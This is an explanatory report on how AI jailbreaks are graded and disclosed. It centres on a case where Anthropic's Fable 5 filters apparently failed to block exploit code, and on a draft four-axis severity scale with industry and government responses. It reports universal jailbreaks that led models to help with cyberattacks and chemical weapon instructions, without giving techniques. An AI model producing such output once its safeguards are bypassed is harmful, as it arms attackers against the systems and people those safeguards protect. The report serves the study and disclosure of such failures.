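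The form of the order is harder to defend. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the order would have let the American keep access if Anthropic had been able to tell the two apart.

Anthropic's description also changed slightly. On June 12 Anthropic described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it also mentioned the exploit code, and still described the episode as routine defensive work that the filters block only as a safety margin. But the list of categories it published afterwards classifies exploit development as a high-risk use, which Fable 5's filters are meant to block. So the filter seems to have failed to block something it was meant to block, even if the result was harmless.

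Several of the most important facts come only from Anthropic, including the contents of the letter, the comparison with other models and the 99% figure. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, independently verified the 99%. In its post, Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought highly of them, which is still a secondhand account. The order, the lifting of the controls and Lutnick's approval don't depend on Anthropic's account.

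### Capability gain

The two sides were arguing largely about the jailbreak's *capability gain*. One way to write this is

G(t) = J \ B(t),

where J is the set of harmful tasks an attacker can do with the jailbroken model, B(t) is the set they could do at time t with everything else, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Anthropic's claim in June was that G was empty. A model can give a forbidden answer, and so fail by the usual measure of attack success, with no capability gain at all.

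The quality of the output matters as well as its subject. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 possible flaws in a program, of which three are real. The attacker still has to work out which three, and an expert who could do that needs the model less. Anthropic therefore counts a high rate of false leads as reducing what the attacker gains from the jailbreak.

### The draft severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for findings that are merely informational, and the highest, CJS-4, is for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

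Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at an expert's level, or a large saving of time for experts | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, without skill at prompting | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
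| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns expertise in handling language models. A technique that only a highly skilled jailbreaker can use may still produce output that impresses a professional hacker, and it would then score high on the first axis and low on the third.

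The assessors add up the four scores, and the total gives an initial level. Adding makes sense if each score works like a logarithm. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is roughly the product of four factors, g for gain, b for breadth, w for weaponization and d for discoverability. Then

log(g · b · w · d) = log g + log b + log w + log d,

so one more point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same amount. Anthropic says only that the scale is logarithmic in spirit, but this reading also explains a special rule. If the capability gain is zero, the product is zero whatever the other factors are, and the draft accordingly tells assessors to stop there and record CJS-0. A zero on one of the other axes can't mean the same thing, because the draft lets the scoring continue.

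Assessors may raise the initial level if they judge that the calculation underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. The draft suggests raising the level in three cases: when the jailbreak has produced a single output dangerous enough to warrant this by itself, when nobody can fix the weakness soon, or when the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would rate CJS-0 on the scale. The technique was easy to use and probably easy to rediscover, but those scores count only if there is a capability gain. An official who doubted the comparison with weaker models would assign a different level based on the same facts.

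### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging component, made public in December 2021. The draft scores how serious it would be, at different times, for someone to jailbreak a model into finding the flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems whose owners had no warning, so it rates as severe on the scale. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that leads a current model to the same discovery gives the attacker nothing new, and its level is zero. In the notation above, J is the same in both cases, but B(t) has grown to include it.

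The example also shows why applying the scale requires discretion. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so a jailbreak that found only Log4Shell in 2021 would have lost points even though the consequences could have been enormous. Anthropic's first reason for raising a jailbreak's severity level covers almost exactly this case, a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

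The floor stops people from discounting a score they have just calculated, but the level can still fall between one assessment and the next. A company that reassesses its old findings after a rival's release may find that several have become less severe without anyone fixing them, so each level needs a date.

### Weak findings that add up

Suppose an intrusion has five steps, and a separate jailbreak unlocks each one. Each jailbreak would score low on breadth, but an attacker who has all five can complete the intrusion, so the set deserves a much higher level than any single jailbreak in it. Two winning teams in Anthropic's 2025 challenge combined narrow jailbreaks in this way.

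Adding up the severity levels of several findings doesn't help show how serious they are together. If, to take an invented figure, each level were four times as serious as the one below, 64 low findings would equal one critical finding, provided their harms simply added. But when the findings are steps in a chain, most of the harm comes at the end, so five low findings might be enough to equal a critical one.

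The draft's third reason for raising a level covers this, but an assessor has to notice the connection. A finding rated as giving no capability gain may never be reviewed again. The company also sees only the findings people report to it. An attacker can do two of the steps with one company's model and three with another's, and neither company would have grounds for raising its own level.

### A baseline that rivals can raise

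When a company decides what to block, it makes sense to consider what other available tools can already do. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a certain flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because defenders gain more from such work than attackers do. Blocking it would inconvenience defenders without hindering attackers, who could use the other models.

The same rule can be bad for the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies each have a jailbreak that unlocks the same dangerous task. Each company's assessor finds that the task is available from the other company and records no gain. Both jailbreaks get CJS-0, so neither company hurries to fix its own, although fixing both would put the task out of reach.

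Safeguards are uneven across models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the least protected model limits how safe the leading models are as a group, and its tests in July found a cheap universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a good result may not last. In early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks.

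The draft's baseline includes comparable publicly deployed resources but doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts if someone has to jailbreak it first, which it probably shouldn't. A better baseline would be whatever would remain available if every company fixed the jailbreaks it knew about. Anthropic's defence in June mostly meets this stricter test, since Anthropic said in its first statement that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

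### Developers who grade their own failures

The floor rule prevents anyone from arguing a calculated level down, but a company can still play down its own failures, because the scores that go into the calculation are judgements. An assessor who wants a low level can record a capability gain of zero, which ends the scoring. In the Fable 5 case, the finding of no gain came from Anthropic, the company under suspicion.

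Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. They also report that severity rubrics are often secret and differ so much that a finding one company rates as most severe might barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Even though it has this access, and the companies listen, they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. Both men have a stake in outside testing, but their complaint is specific and based on experience.

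They suggest that companies publish their rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and let researchers who disagree with a grade appeal to such an expert. Company leaders would have to sign off on any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include these decisions. The company would still have influence, but systematic undergrading would become visible.

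Resilient Cyber makes a similar objection to the ownership of the scale. If the companies whose models are being assessed also maintain the scale, they will face the same doubts as software vendors who rate their own vulnerabilities. The article favours moving the work to an established security organisation such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, called AIVSS. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias.

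### What software security learned about scores

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used CVSS for nearly two decades as a shared way to discuss how bad a flaw is. Resilient Cyber welcomes a shared vocabulary for jailbreaks but warns against ranking fixes by score.

CVSS rates a flaw's severity without considering whether attackers are exploiting it or can reach the affected machine. According to Resilient Cyber, one study found that choosing what to repair by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS in its rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers those factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30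 days. Organisations that use it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work.

Anthropic's draft shares part of this weakness. Discoverability and ease of weaponization concern how soon an attack could happen, but no axis measures whether anyone is already carrying one out. Anthropic does consider active use when it decides how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Waiting for such evidence would be a poor policy, but a company could use an estimate of the chance of use within a month, like the one from EPSS, to help rank findings below the top level.

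Resilient Cyber also recommends that scores reflect where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far worse against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. The deployment matters less when the attacker uses a chat window and wants only the text of an answer, since that text is equally useful wherever it came from.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can only rate the severity of jailbreaks it learns about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the ways outside researchers could report a jailbreak as of August 2026.

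| Company and subject | How to report | What the researcher can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Open to anyone | No pay and no confidentiality agreement; may publish once the timing is agreed, and may tell other companies |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty, for accepted applicants | May not disclose even fixed jailbreaks without consent |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty, for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings |
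| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal form | No acknowledgement of feedback and no promise of action |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Email address | No stated process |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme | Nothing specific to jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the xAI address, with redacted evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

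The most open programme in the table covers cyberattacks, and the two most restrictive cover weapons that could kill far more people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the government's order. The difference may also be justified, because defenders can use a published software flaw to protect their systems, while a published route to weapons instructions mostly helps people who want the weapon.

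Keeping jailbreaks confidential helps prevent misuse. Anyone can use a jailbreak posted on social media until the company blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. They object mainly that confidentiality agreements have no end date and may prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who won't sign can publish the jailbreak or keep quiet, and both are worse for safety than reporting it to the company.

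A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so a company could lower a finding's severity score by having its discoverer agree to keep it secret. The lower score is fair if the technique is hard to find, but someone else will probably find a simple rewording soon, in which case the agreement changes very little.

The alternative comes from software security. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected reports of flaws, told every affected vendor and arranged for the findings to stay private for a limited time before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade reports on one rubric, pay rewards from a fund supported by the companies and publish how long each company takes to fix its models. It could also solve the problem of A and B, since it would see both reports.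 In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it depends on the companies choosing to take part.

Experts dispute how well the analogy between jailbreaks and software bugs holds. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre, examines it. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic's retrained filter supports their claim, at least for one narrow technique. But if a weakness has no quick fix, the jailbreak may still work when a fixed period of silence ends, so a clearinghouse would need to be able to extend that period.

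### What happened to the scale

The idea spread from one company to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, within a few months. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10, 2026, that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum includes OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the proposal comes from a broader group of companies than the July draft.

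The Forum's members already exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. A shared severity scale would let a company that receives a warning judge its urgency without first learning the sender's private rubric. But the scale is only a proposal, so members don't have to publish their scores, and none appears to have announced that it will. Anthropic does use the scale's vocabulary in its claim to have found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

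No government appears to have adopted either scale. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models but chose not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether it grades jailbreaks. A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), argues that AI lacks a common measure of hazard and proposes that federal agencies set one within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Those levels would apply to models and the safeguards each one needs, so a dangerous model with one trivial jailbreak would rate high on that scale but zero on Anthropic's.

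Anthropic's draft also doesn't set a level at which a government should take a model offline. Even if it had existed in June, the two sides could still have disagreed about the capability gain and how to respond to it. The company's other promises from June 30 may matter more in the next dispute. It committed to giving government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notifying officials of significant jailbreaks, and handing over new safeguards for independent testing. With that access, officials could make their own comparison of a jailbroken model with its rivals before deciding whether to suspend it.
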